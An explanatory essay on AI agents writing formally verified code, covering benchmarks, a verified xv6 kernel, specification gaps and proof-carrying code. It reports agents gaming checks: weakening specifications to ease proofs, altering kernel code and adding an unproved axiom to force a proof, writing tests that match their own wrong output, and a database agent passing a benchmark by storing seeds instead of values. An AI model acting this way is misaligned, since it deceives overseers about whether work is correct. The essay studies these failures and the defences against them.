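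Two programs can also be consistent with each other and still be wrong. In one task from *WideSWE*, two programs in the error-tracking service Sentry had to exchange structured information about an error. The agent made both the sender and the receiver use a plain text name instead. Its tests passed because it had written them to expect the plain text name too.

### Properties nobody has written down

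An overseer can compare an agent's result with a written request, but some invariants aren't written down. Suppose a bank's policy is that staff must pay out an account's balance before closing the account, but no code, contract or schema records this. Any checker will accept a `close` function that discards the balance and correctly reduces the total.

*From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) proposes comparing a model's code with a description the model wrote beforehand, because a description written afterwards can simply restate the code. The comparison can reveal a step that the model described and then left out, but it misses any requirement absent from both the description and the code.

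The bank's policy is easy to summarise, unlike a maximum or a secret. The contract for `close` needs only one line, `requires balances[name] == 0`. Once someone who knows the policy adds that line, a verifier can check each caller separately, and even agents that don't know the policy will have to follow it.

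## How well agents build proofs that span modules

Local checks can protect a large program only if someone writes the contracts and invariants and proves that the code meets them. Agents now do much of this well for a single function, but they are less reliable when the proof of one function depends on what another guarantees.

### Proofs of single functions

The usual benchmark for single functions is DafnyBench, a set of over 750 programs with about 53,000 lines of code in total. Each program comes with its contracts, and the model must add hints, such as loop invariants and intermediate assertions, until Dafny's verifier accepts the program. When Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark, the best model succeeded on 68% of the programs.

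The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a rerun in which the best newer model reached about 89%. In *DafnyPro*, Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) reached 86% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, by building a better system around it.

These scores may overstate general ability. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) questions what DafnyBench measures, because one model improved so much on it after further training that it beat far larger commercial models. The task is also local, since the contracts are already there and the model doesn't have to work out what one function must guarantee to another.

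### Contracts for chains of functions

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested that missing skill with a benchmark called DafnyCOMP. They took 300 verified programs, each a chain of two to five functions in which one function's output is the next one's input. They removed the contracts and asked 13 models to write new ones, with up to eight independent attempts per program.

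Several models wrote valid Dafny syntax for at least 99% of the programs. But the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced contracts that passed verification for only 7%, and most models stayed below 2%. In the version that Xu and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, the best result on these chains was 2%. They also added 100 programs with branching calls, which were too hard for the models as well.

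One of their examples is a function that adds up the digits of a number, so that 305 gives 8:

```text
method digitSum(n: int) returns (sum: int)
    requires n >= 0
    ensures  sum >= 0
```

Suppose a model leaves out the last line. The function's code is still correct, and the verifier accepts it. But the next function in the chain requires an input of at least 0, and the verifier can't prove that without the missing line, so it rejects the call.

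In a sample of 900 failures, 39% involved incompatible contracts. In 22%, the contracts or loop invariants contradicted the code, and in 14% the model failed to maintain an argument that had to hold through every pass of a loop. The rest had other causes, including syntax errors and timeouts.

The way Xu and colleagues built their benchmark is evidence against their conclusion that the architecture of current models prevents this kind of reasoning. They had Claude Sonnet 4 translate Python programs into verified Dafny one fragment at a time, with up to ten rounds of revision based on the verifier's messages, and it succeeded on 47% of 1,200 programs. The same model verified only 3.3% of the benchmark when it had to write all the contracts at once.

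The tasks differ, since a translator can choose how to write the code. Still, Claude Sonnet 4 could produce contracts that fit together when it worked in small steps and got feedback. Lin and colleagues' agents, which also got feedback from a verifier, wrote contracts for 210 functions in a certificate parser.

### Whole projects in Lean

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with feedback on larger programs. It turned parts of 43 open-source projects into Lean, with 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. In its main mode, the agent writes both the code and the proofs. Earlier benchmarks of comparable size, such as VeruSAGE-Bench with 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust systems, supply the finished code.

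People set the data types, function signatures and specifications in advance. In a small bank example, one specification requires a new account to have a balance of 0. The agent has to write the function that creates accounts and prove that it meets this requirement for every possible ledger and every unused account name.

Each agent had 90 minutes per project and could run Lean at any time. A project counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification.

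| Agent | Solved, writing code and proofs | Solved, writing proofs only |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning effort | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 |

The best agent proved 87% of the individual specifications and completed 27 of the 43 projects. A project has 63 specifications on average, so if failures were independent, an agent with that success rate would complete a typical project about once in 5,000 tries. The best agent completed far more because its failures were concentrated in a few projects. There were ten projects that no agent completed in either mode, and they contain all 219 specifications that no agent ever proved.

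### Properties of every reachable state

One of the ten is a smart contract that works as a piggy bank. Every agent, in both modes, proved the same 17 specifications and failed to prove the same six. The 17 each concern a single call, such as the rule that inserting a negative amount fails, while the six concern every state the blockchain can reach or a whole history of transactions.

One of the six resembles the ledger's invariant. The piggy bank stores its own balance, which must equal the balance the blockchain records for it whenever no outgoing payments are waiting. The usual step-by-step proof doesn't work with the property as stated, because the property doesn't cover states in which a payment is waiting. The agent has to find and prove an invariant that also covers those states, for example that the two balances differ by exactly the amount waiting.

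Crossing a module boundary appears to matter little in Ye and colleagues' data, although they attribute many failures to invariants that cross modules. Within a project, specifications that mention another module failed barely more often than the rest. The failure rate was 14.9 percentage points higher for specifications that use a supplied definition, and 11.7 points higher for those that call the same function repeatedly. The hardest kind, which failed 47% of the time, requires a result to account for every relevant input.

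The number of files therefore seems to matter less than the number of states or calls that a property covers. The agents had access to the whole project in these tests, but for the piggy bank they lacked an invariant that wasn't in any file.

Agents that completed a project usually built a library of lemmas, intermediate theorems that later proofs can use. In 80 of the 82 complete solutions, at least one lemma was used to prove two or more specifications. Specifications were harder to prove when they required long chains of lemmas. In the mode where agents also wrote the code, other runs proved 84% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 had proved without lemmas, but only 51% of those it had proved using a chain of four or more.

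### When the agent also writes the code

An agent that writes the code can make its proofs easier. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. It then proved all 250 specifications in those projects, compared with 201 for the original algorithms. The test's rules allow this, but a company that needs the faster algorithm would have to say so in the specification or measure the speed separately.

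The freedom to write the code can also make the task harder. In 17 cases, an agent solved a project when it was given the code but not when it had to write the code too. On a text-encoding library, GPT-5.5 proved 36 of 46 specifications for the supplied code and none for its own.

Some rewrites broke existing proofs or stopped other parts of the project from compiling. Modular verification would prevent many of the broken proofs, because a caller's proof would rely only on the called function's contract. In Lean, however, a proof can refer to a function's body, so changing the body can invalidate proofs in other files. An agent can avoid this by proving a lemma that states what the function guarantees and using only that lemma in other proofs.

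Agents rarely revised the code when a proof was difficult. They usually settled on an implementation in the first half of the session and spent the rest adding to the proofs, even when a different implementation might have been easier to verify.

### Proving that a specification cannot be met

Sometimes a proof fails because the specification is wrong. Vero therefore has an audit route, in which an agent can submit a proof that the task is impossible. The grader accepts three kinds:

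- The supplied code violates at least one specification.
- No implementation can satisfy a particular specification. If S(*i*) means that implementation *i* satisfies specification S, the agent proves ¬∃*i* S(*i*), meaning that no such *i* exists.
- Each specification in a group can be satisfied alone, but no implementation satisfies them all.

Suppose the ledger has three specifications for `close`: it must remove the account without changing the other balances, it must leave `total` unchanged, and afterwards `total` must equal the sum of the balances. An agent could satisfy any one of these, but not all three. If Ana, Ben and Cal hold 50, 30 and 20 and Cal's account closes, the second specification requires a total of 100 and the third requires 80.

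While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues used proofs of impossibility to find several errors that human reviewers had missed. Such proofs could also help an overseer, because an agent that reports a request as impossible may have given up too early, and Lean can check its proof. This method won't catch a specification that can be satisfied but states the wrong requirement.

### A verified operating-system kernel

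In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used agents on a much larger proof, which verified the kernel of xv6, a small operating system for teaching. A kernel is the core of an operating system and manages memory, files and running programs. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, runs on several processors at once, and wasn't designed with verification in mind.

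They verified the 8,725 machine instructions that the compiler produced, so the result doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. The project took 102 days. Agents running in Claude Code wrote about 1.27 million lines for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, and other tools generated another 0.33 million.

The main theorem is about what the system can print. If a user types `echo hello world`, for example, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few permitted error messages. This holds for every possible timing of the processors, and a power failure can't corrupt the files that the next session depends on. To prove it, the agents had to verify the file system, memory management and several small programs that run on the kernel.

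Each kernel function has four kinds of file:

1. A specification file contains the function's contract.
2. A code file contains facts about its machine instructions, mostly generated by a script.
3. A proof file shows that the instructions meet the contract, assuming that the functions it calls meet theirs.
4. A link file replaces those assumptions with the actual proofs for the called functions.

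Applying the call rule for contracts to a whole kernel let agents work in parallel once they had agreed on the contracts between their functions. The proofs used concurrent separation logic, whose frame rule allowed an agent to ignore memory that its function didn't own.

Early in the project, a function's specification, proof and supporting definitions were all in one file. Agents often changed the specification to make the proof easier, sometimes so much that it guaranteed nothing useful. Splitting the three into separate files made it clearer to the agents which files they should not change.

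### Counting file names locally

One invariant of the file system spans every directory on the disk. A file can have several names in different directories, and its record stores the number of names. This count must match the number of directory entries that refer to the file, or the kernel might delete a file that still has a name. Checking this directly would mean searching every directory after each change.

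Kaashoek and Zeldovich made the check local by adding ghost tokens:

- When the kernel adds a name for a file, it raises the file's count by one and the directory receives a token.
- The file's own invariant requires its count to equal the number of tokens that directories hold for it.
- When the kernel removes a name, the directory gives back its token and the count falls by one.

Suppose a file has two names, so its count is 2 and there are two tokens. If the kernel removes one name, the count and the number of tokens both fall to 1, and the proof involves only that file and the directory that held the name. The proof also shows that the count can't fall below zero, because a directory with a token to give back must have added one to the count earlier. The tokens serve the same purpose as the ghost sum in the ledger.

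### Where the agents needed direction

Agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but poor at choosing the concepts to write specifications in. For the file system, they first wrote specifications that described the contents of individual disk blocks, which became very long and broke after small changes. The agents finished the proofs after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them define files, directories and the file-system tree as separate concepts. People also had to work out which function owned which shared data.

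When a goal was too vague, agents kept adding lemmas and special cases for days without getting closer to a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal. Three of the hardest parts took three tries. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

Other agents could sometimes give a stuck agent the direction it needed. One agent spent about two days revising a failing design for the buffer cache, which keeps copies of disk blocks in memory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then had two other agents review the plan. After about ten rounds of comments over a few hours, the first agent finished the proof in about two hours. This suggests that a person doesn't always have to supply the design, although in this case people saw that the agent was stuck and set up the review.

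A failed proof could also mean that the code was wrong. The function `ialloc` reserves a record for a new file, and an agent had to prove that nothing else could change the record before `ialloc` finished. In one attempt, the agent altered the kernel's code to make the proof work. In another, it added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich caught the first change because the agent had no permission to submit code to the official project, and the second because an automatic report lists every axiom the main theorem uses.

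The proof was impossible because a different function, `iput`, marked a file's record as free before it had finished using it, so another process could reserve the record too early. The agent working on `ialloc` never found this bug. After Kaashoek and Zeldovich fixed `iput`, the proof was possible but still difficult.

### Two correct proofs that did not fit together

The project uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in a text-search program. One of them shows why verifying functions separately is not enough. The kernel had two ways of sending text to the console, one for its own messages and one for program output. Both checked whether the device had room for more text and then sent it, and the agents had verified each of them.

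But both proofs assumed exclusive control of the device. When the researchers combined the proofs, Rocq could not accept both assumptions. In practice, if the device had room for only one more character, both functions could detect the free space and each send a character, which would overflow the device. The fix was a single lock that each function must hold. A review of either function alone could easily have missed the problem, because the mistake is visible only when the two are considered together.

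The main theorem restricts what the system can print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that stopped forever would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 and saw it respond, so the kernel doesn't always stop, but a program might still wait forever. They also did not prove that a program's private data stays hidden from other programs.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove the same property of 239 test programs in 123 open-source libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The programs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests libraries by feeding them large numbers of generated inputs. Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

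The result applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) also reports that Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. In some libraries, it had to fix such bugs before it could complete the proofs.

These proofs cover far more inputs than testing could, but they don't show that the libraries give correct answers. The faulty `close` function would pass, because it leaves the ledger with the wrong total without crashing. If the test program also asserted that the total matches the balances, the same kind of proof would catch the error. Programmers could extend this method to invariants by adding such assertions to the tests they already have. The proofs also don't cover library code that the test programs never run.

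All the libraries share one property, so nobody had to write a separate specification for each. This makes the approach easier to scale than Vero's, where every project has its own specifications.

### Why the results differ so much

It may seem odd that models failed on chains of five functions while agents verified a whole kernel. The conditions were very different.

| | DafnyCOMP | Vero | xv6 |
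| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | Up to 8 attempts per program | 90 minutes per project | 102 days |
| Feedback from the checker | None in the main test | Throughout | Throughout |
| Design of contracts or lemmas | The model | The agent | Agents, with close human direction |
| After a failure | Counted as a failure | Counted as a failure | People revised the goal and tried again |

Feedback probably explains much of the gap between DafnyCOMP and the other two, since Claude Sonnet 4 did much better when it built the benchmark's programs than when it took the test. The models also matter, as DafnyCOMP tested models from 2024 and 2025, while the xv6 project used Fable, a newer and more capable Claude model, to direct its larger tasks.

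More time would probably have helped the slower agents in Vero. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 were still writing proofs when their 90 minutes ran out, and they had not attempted about 78% of the specifications they left unproved. But the best agent solved 25 projects in the first 45 minutes and only two more in the next 45. In the xv6 project, agents sometimes worked for days on a bad design without improving it.

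The strongest agents, then, seem to struggle mainly with finding the right invariants and concepts, not with using them in proofs. One way to test this would be to give an agent the fuller invariant for the piggy bank and see whether it can then prove the six remaining specifications.

The projects also look better than the benchmarks because researchers count their results differently. A benchmark would have recorded the discarded attempts on xv6 as failures, but the published project counts only the final success. That is reasonable for showing what people and agents can achieve together, but it gives less indication of how often an agent would succeed alone.

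### What proofs cost

Before agents, proofs on this scale were rare because they took so much human labour. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof of seL4, an earlier verified kernel, at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Kaashoek and Zeldovich finished their proof of xv6 in 102 days, although they built on logic and hardware models that others had developed since the seL4 proof. In Vero, the best agent cost about $67 per project attempted, or about $106 per project solved.

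The proofs have also become much longer. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) reports that the proofs for the 123 libraries run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it hardly matters if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. Kaashoek and Zeldovich worked this way and did not read most of their agents' proofs. But long proofs still take computing time to check, about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine for all of xv6. An agent later translated the development into Lean, which roughly halved its length and made it about five times faster to check, so some of that time was avoidable.

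Changing a specification takes more work than writing a new proof, because other proofs may depend on the old version. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich strengthened the kernel's specifications to prove the `echo` example, they needed many rounds of changes, each of which took about an hour.

After each change to xv6's source, an agent needed several hours to repair the proofs. That would be too slow for a team that changes its program dozens of times a day. Part of the delay comes from verifying machine code, since even a small edit can move instructions and addresses throughout the compiled kernel. A proof about the source code would avoid that problem, but it would apply to the running program only if the compiler were correct.

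## Whether a proved specification says what was meant

A verifier checks code only against a specification, not against what people want the program to do. If the specification leaves out a requirement, the verifier can accept code that violates it, no matter how long the proof is.

### Three gaps in the ledger's specification

If the agent that wrote the faulty `close` function gives it no postcondition, the verifier checks only that the function can't crash and that it finishes. It then accepts the function without proving anything about the balances or the total.

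A postcondition can also be too weak. This version of `close` guarantees that the account is gone and that the total matches the balances:

```java
// requires total == sum(balances)
// modifies balances, total
// ensures  name is not in balances
// ensures  total == sum(balances)
void close(String name) {
    balances.clear();
    total = 0;
}
```

The function deletes every customer's account. The verifier accepts it because an empty ledger doesn't contain the named account and has a total of 0. The contract needs another line stating that all other balances stay the same.

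Even with that line and a correct body, the specification may lack a global invariant. Suppose another file stores standing orders, which are monthly instructions to pay into an account, and each order should refer to an open account. The corrected `close` removes Cal's account, subtracts its balance from the total and changes nothing else. A month later, a standing order pays 10 to Cal. Because `deposit` treats a missing account as one that holds 0, it opens a new account for Cal with a balance of 10, yet every contract holds and the total is right. An agent could read all of Ledger.java without finding the mistake.

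### Verified programs with little to prove

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (*Verified but Vacuous*, 2026) measured how often postconditions are missing from programs that a model wrote and a verifier accepted. They reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 short problems in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark.

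Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs (99.1%). Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to something defined in the separate specification file. On two other sets of Python problems, Dafny accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of programs, and 2.7% and 2.3% of those, respectively, had such a postcondition.

These figures don't show that models avoid writing postconditions when asked for them. The reproduced prompt didn't ask for any, and its worked example listed expected results instead of postconditions. Dafny assumes these results during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. The researchers also tested only one model.

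The test for a tied postcondition is syntactic, too. It searches for a name from the specification file, so it rejects `ensures result == 2 * x`, which may be a complete contract for a function that doubles a number, but it would accept a reference to a named condition that is always true. Most of the programs did work, with 92.6% passing HumanEval's basic tests, but the 99.1% acceptance rate was very weak evidence of that.

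Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects any component without a tied postcondition. They ran it on two sets of problems in Rust, then ran hidden tests on the programs in which every component had passed. In the first set, 124 of 1,080 programs (11.5%) failed the tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) in the second. Inadequate specifications may have caused some of these failures, but so may errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust, and the researchers did not separate these causes.

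Working code also often had a poor contract. In the second set, 1,316 programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 (41%) also passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which cover the precondition and postcondition. An agent that later edits a caller would rely on those contracts, so an inaccurate one can cause errors even if the code it describes is correct.

### Comparing contracts with a reference

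In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined contracts more directly by having five models write contracts and proofs for 762 Rust functions. They checked the results with Verus, a verifier for Rust, and judged each new contract against the function's existing reference contract. All five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, are well behind current ones.

VerusEval scores each contract in six ways. Two of the scores, similarity of wording and another model's opinion, are only descriptive. A third records how far the file got through the verifier. The remaining three can flag a contract that the verifier has accepted:

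| Check | What it looks for | Accepted contracts flagged |
| --- | --- | ---: |
| Triviality | A precondition that is never true or a postcondition that is always true | 1.5% |
| Examples | A wrong verdict on a correct result, a wrong result or an invalid input | 23.6% |
| Comparison | A failed proof that the contract is equivalent to the reference | 53.2% |

Let P and Q be the model's precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ the reference ones. The contracts are equivalent if Verus can prove four implications: P₀ ⇒ P, P ⇒ P₀, Q ⇒ Q₀ and Q₀ ⇒ Q. Which implication fails suggests what is wrong. In one task, a function had to return a shortest list from a collection, but the model's postcondition required only that the result have the right length. For a collection of [1, 2] and [3], it permits [9], so Q does not imply Q₀.

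Of 7,081 accepted contracts, 42.3% passed all three checks, and at least one check flagged 53.5%. The rest had an incomplete check. Some flagged contracts may still be correct, because Verus can fail to find a proof that exists. The researchers had a specific counterexample or a proof of triviality for 44.7% of the flagged contracts, or about 24% of all accepted ones.

Models whose work Verus accepted on more tasks didn't reliably write better contracts. DeepSeek-Reasoner's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher than Llama's, but there was no clear difference in how well the two models' contracts matched the references. A team that chose a model by its acceptance rate could therefore get more proofs but no better specifications.

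The reference contracts had errors too. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 that looked suspicious, and reviewers judged 36 of them probably defective. One lacked a guarantee it should have had. When the researchers restored that guarantee, 10 of the 11 model-written contracts that had failed the comparison were equivalent to the reference, so the models had been right in those 10 cases.

### Testing a specification

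A programmer can test a postcondition by running it on results known to be right or wrong. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal have account balances of 50, 30 and 20, and the program closes Cal's account. The table shows which results three increasingly strict postconditions accept, assuming the bank allows an account that holds money to be closed.

| Ledger afterwards | Correct? | Account is gone | Total also matches | Other balances also unchanged |
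| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana 50, Ben 30, total 80 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Ana 50, Ben 30, total 100 | No | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| No accounts, total 0 | No | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Post2Exe, one of the checks that Vempaty and colleagues used, automates this by turning a postcondition into a small program. Their example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. If its postcondition requires only a result of at least 0, the verifier accepts a function that always returns 0. Running the postcondition on the list 5, 3, 7 with the wrong answer 0 shows that it accepts wrong answers.

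Wang and colleagues altered good contracts in known ways to find out what such examples miss. The examples detected 81.8% of 943 altered contracts, including 334 of the 415 with weakened postconditions, but none of the 72 with postconditions that were too strict. The code still satisfied those stricter postconditions, so every correct result in the examples did too. The search contract that wrongly required the earliest match would also go undetected, unless a person supplied a different result that should also be allowed.

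Mutation testing changes the code instead. For example, the programmer deletes the line in `close` that updates the total and runs the verifier again. If the proof still passes, the contract doesn't constrain the total. This method needs no list of wrong results, but some changes don't affect what the program does, and the verifier should accept those. A rejection isn't conclusive either, because the change may only have broken a hint that the proof needed.

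A specification can also assume something impossible. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of models that translate mathematics into Lean. The models received a deliberately wrong step, which said that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). One model declared *x* to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false statement became provable. Similarly, if the ledger never allows negative balances and `close` requires the account to have one, the verifier will accept any body for `close`.

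To rule this out for a precondition P, a programmer can give one reachable state in which P is true. For the postcondition, the requirement is

∀*s* (P(*s*) ⇒ ∃*s′* Q(*s*, *s′*))

For every permitted starting state *s*, at least one final state *s′* must satisfy the postcondition. Vero's audit route lets an agent prove that some permitted starting state has no such final state. But a postcondition that is always true passes this check, so a programmer still needs to test contracts against wrong results or mutations to find weak ones.

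Probably none of these methods would find the missing rule about standing orders. Someone would list a leftover order among the wrong results only if they had already thought of the rule, and changing lines in `close` can't reveal a connection that appears in neither the code nor the contract.

### A database that didn't store its values

The best-known recent example of an unstated requirement comes from *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), in which agents built key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The agents repeatedly designed, coded and tested each store to make it as fast as possible.

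After about 12 rounds without progress, one store became about six times faster on a standard benchmark. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values. The benchmark calculated each value from its key and a small seed. The agent had noticed this, so its store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value at every read. Each read returned exactly what the benchmark had written, and the store passed every correctness check.

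The saving in memory explains the speed. The paper's main workload has 250 million 100-byte values, which take up 25 gigabytes. The same number of seeds takes 4 gigabytes, which could fit in memory. But a real customer's data can't be recalculated from a seed, so the store would have been useless outside the benchmark.

The store passed tests but was not proved correct, and a proof could have exposed the trick. If the specification required a read to return the last value written, for every possible value, the proof would fail. There are far more possible 100-byte values than 16-byte seeds, so no program could recover them all from seeds. An example specification in the paper includes the rule that a read returns the last value written. Formalizing that rule would have been enough, as long as it wasn't limited to the benchmark's values.

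Liu and colleagues recommend adding hidden randomness to test values and checking that data survives a restart. They also have another agent read the code periodically, look for such shortcuts and write new tests. *GenDB-V* (2026) describes databases that agents write and formally verify. Its specification explicitly requires the code that builds the storage to preserve all input data. Agents can't edit the specification files, so they can't make a proof easier by weakening that requirement.

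Other omissions are harder to anticipate. Liu and colleagues gave an agent an 8-gigabyte memory limit, and its first working store used all 8 gigabytes while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of testing. The researchers had assumed that any reasonable design would leave some memory free. After they added a field for spare memory to the specification, the agent left about 15% free.

### Does cheap proof only move the difficulty?

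Some researchers conclude from cases like these that making proofs easier to produce mostly shifts the difficulty to other tasks. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a formal verification company, argue that the bottleneck is now choosing specifications, models and assumptions. *Mind the Intent Gap* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents' work in general, because agents have sped up production but teams still take as long as before to write down what they want.

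There is good evidence that models struggle with this step. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean could process 89.5% of the agent's statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another test, Claude had to describe how Etcd, a widely used data store, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude's description was close to the one in the original research paper on the method and had little to do with Etcd's actual code.

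Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, whose team overlaps with the one behind the key-value store, give a more general argument. They distinguish three gaps:

- The **requirement gap** is the difference between what people want and what they have written down.
- The **model gap** is the difference between the conditions that the check assumes and those in the real world.
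- The **evaluation gap** is the possibility that a program passes its checks but still violates a written requirement under the assumed conditions.

A sound proof closes the evaluation gap but not the other two gaps. The key-value store's specification reportedly omitted the requirement to store whatever values customers supply, and the benchmark was based on the wrong assumption that values would be predictable. The store would also have passed a proof based on that assumption.

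Krentsel and colleagues also argue that nobody can certify that the requirement gap is closed, partly because people discover what they want by seeing what a program does. A manager may realise only after an agent has paid a large refund that such refunds need approval. This seems right, but it is a reason to keep revising specifications, as they recommend, rather than to stop writing them.

Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, are more optimistic about formal specifications. They spent $50 having agents build a key-value store. It was fast but lost some updates because the written requirements were vague about what should happen across several operations. They argue that a formal contract would prevent an agent from quietly choosing a convenient interpretation, and that if the contract still had a gap, people could trace the problem to a particular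 clause and fix it.

Zheng and colleagues propose a library of reviewed specifications for common database operations and guarantees, so that each new project doesn't have to start from nothing. This is plausible for databases, which share a small vocabulary, but they have not tested it. They also found that proving a program used far more tokens than writing it.

Data compression is a better case for their side, because the important requirement is short and rarely changes. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean. Its main theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original:

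decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*

Agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip to make it faster. Lean checked the theorem after each change, so the agents could try risky changes without a person reading each one. In one test, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a program in Rust, though other libraries were even faster. But a program that compressed nothing and returned its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so the project still needs benchmarks.

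Both sides expect people to spend more of their effort on specifications, and Lorica reports that Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects this too. Testing also requires a specification, so proof does more than move the difficulty. Someone who writes a test for `close` has to decide what the total should be afterwards, just as someone who writes a contract does. Tested code may still fail in a case nobody tried, a problem that a proof removes.

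How much work remains depends on the program. The theorem for lean-zip is one line long and has stayed useful through many rewrites. The ledger's rules come from a bank's policies, which may be numerous and unwritten, and may change often. For software like that, I expect specification to become the largest part of the work once agents can reliably do the proofs, though none of these works measures how effort divides between specification and proof.

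An incomplete specification can also be useful. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model translate one of the company's software libraries into Lean and look for problems. The work led to 16 proposed bug fixes, though it did not prove the library correct.

For the ledger, a complaint from Cal might prompt someone to write down that every standing order must refer to an open account. With that invariant and the back-references described earlier, the verifier would reject `close` until it dealt with the orders.

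## What is left for an overseer to check

An overseer is the person or automated process that accepts or rejects an agent's change. Once a verifier enforces the rule about standing orders, the overseer no longer has to search the program for code that breaks it. Someone must still decide whether the rule is right, and notice if an agent changes it.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea of accepting a stranger's code because it comes with a proof dates from the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed it to let an operating system's kernel run programs from untrusted authors. One use was packet filters, which pick out the network traffic that an application needs. A faulty filter inside the kernel could damage anything in memory, but checking every step as the filter runs slows it down.

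In their method, called proof-carrying code, the author of the program does the hard part. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), describes the steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as which memory a program may read and what must be true when it finishes.
2. The producer writes the program and proves that it obeys the policy, supplying loop invariants and anything else the proof needs.
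3. The receiver works out from the delivered program what a proof would have to show, and checks that the delivered proof shows it.
4. If the check succeeds, the program can run any number of times without further checks.

The third step removes the need to trust the producer. A proof about a different program fails the check. If somebody alters the program and its proof and the check still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy. A simple version of the proof checker took "only a couple of pages of code", short enough for people to examine closely. The packet filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in a standard system that interpreted each instruction.

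Necula doubted that people could prove programs of realistic size this way and expected compilers to generate the proofs instead. Agents have since proved a whole kernel, so producing the proof is less of an obstacle than it was. The policy is harder to write for a ledger than for a packet filter, because one memory policy served every filter, whereas the bank has to write rules about its own accounts.

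*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the same division of labour to agents' actions, such as buying services or delegating work. Before an operation can run, the agent must supply a proof that the operation preserves the constraints the parties agreed on. A separate system checks the proof and controls access to the operation.

### The trusted base

A proof means what it says only if certain other things are right. Together they form the trusted base. For the ledger, it includes:

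- the specification, with the definitions it uses, such as `sum`;
- the verifier and any solver it relies on;
- the compiler and the hardware;
- whatever the proof assumes about libraries and outside services;
- the settings that determine which files the verifier checks.

Verifiers for everyday languages are much larger than Necula's checker. Philipp (2026) explains in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that Verus, a verifier for Rust, turns a program and its contracts into logical queries. It accepts the program if the solver z3 finds every query unsatisfiable, which means no counterexample exists. Anyone can check a counterexample that z3 finds, but they have nothing to inspect when z3 reports that there is none.

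Philipp had agents extend z3 to write a certificate for each such answer, and build verified programs to check the certificates. These programs certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages. The project also found errors that undermined the results of three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including z3.

A bad edit is probably more likely to get through in some other way than through a solver error. When Philipp planted defects to test the system, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the surrounding process let attacks through in six places. In earlier tests, a version of one checker with its exit commands swapped still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected.

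### Keeping the specification out of the agent's reach

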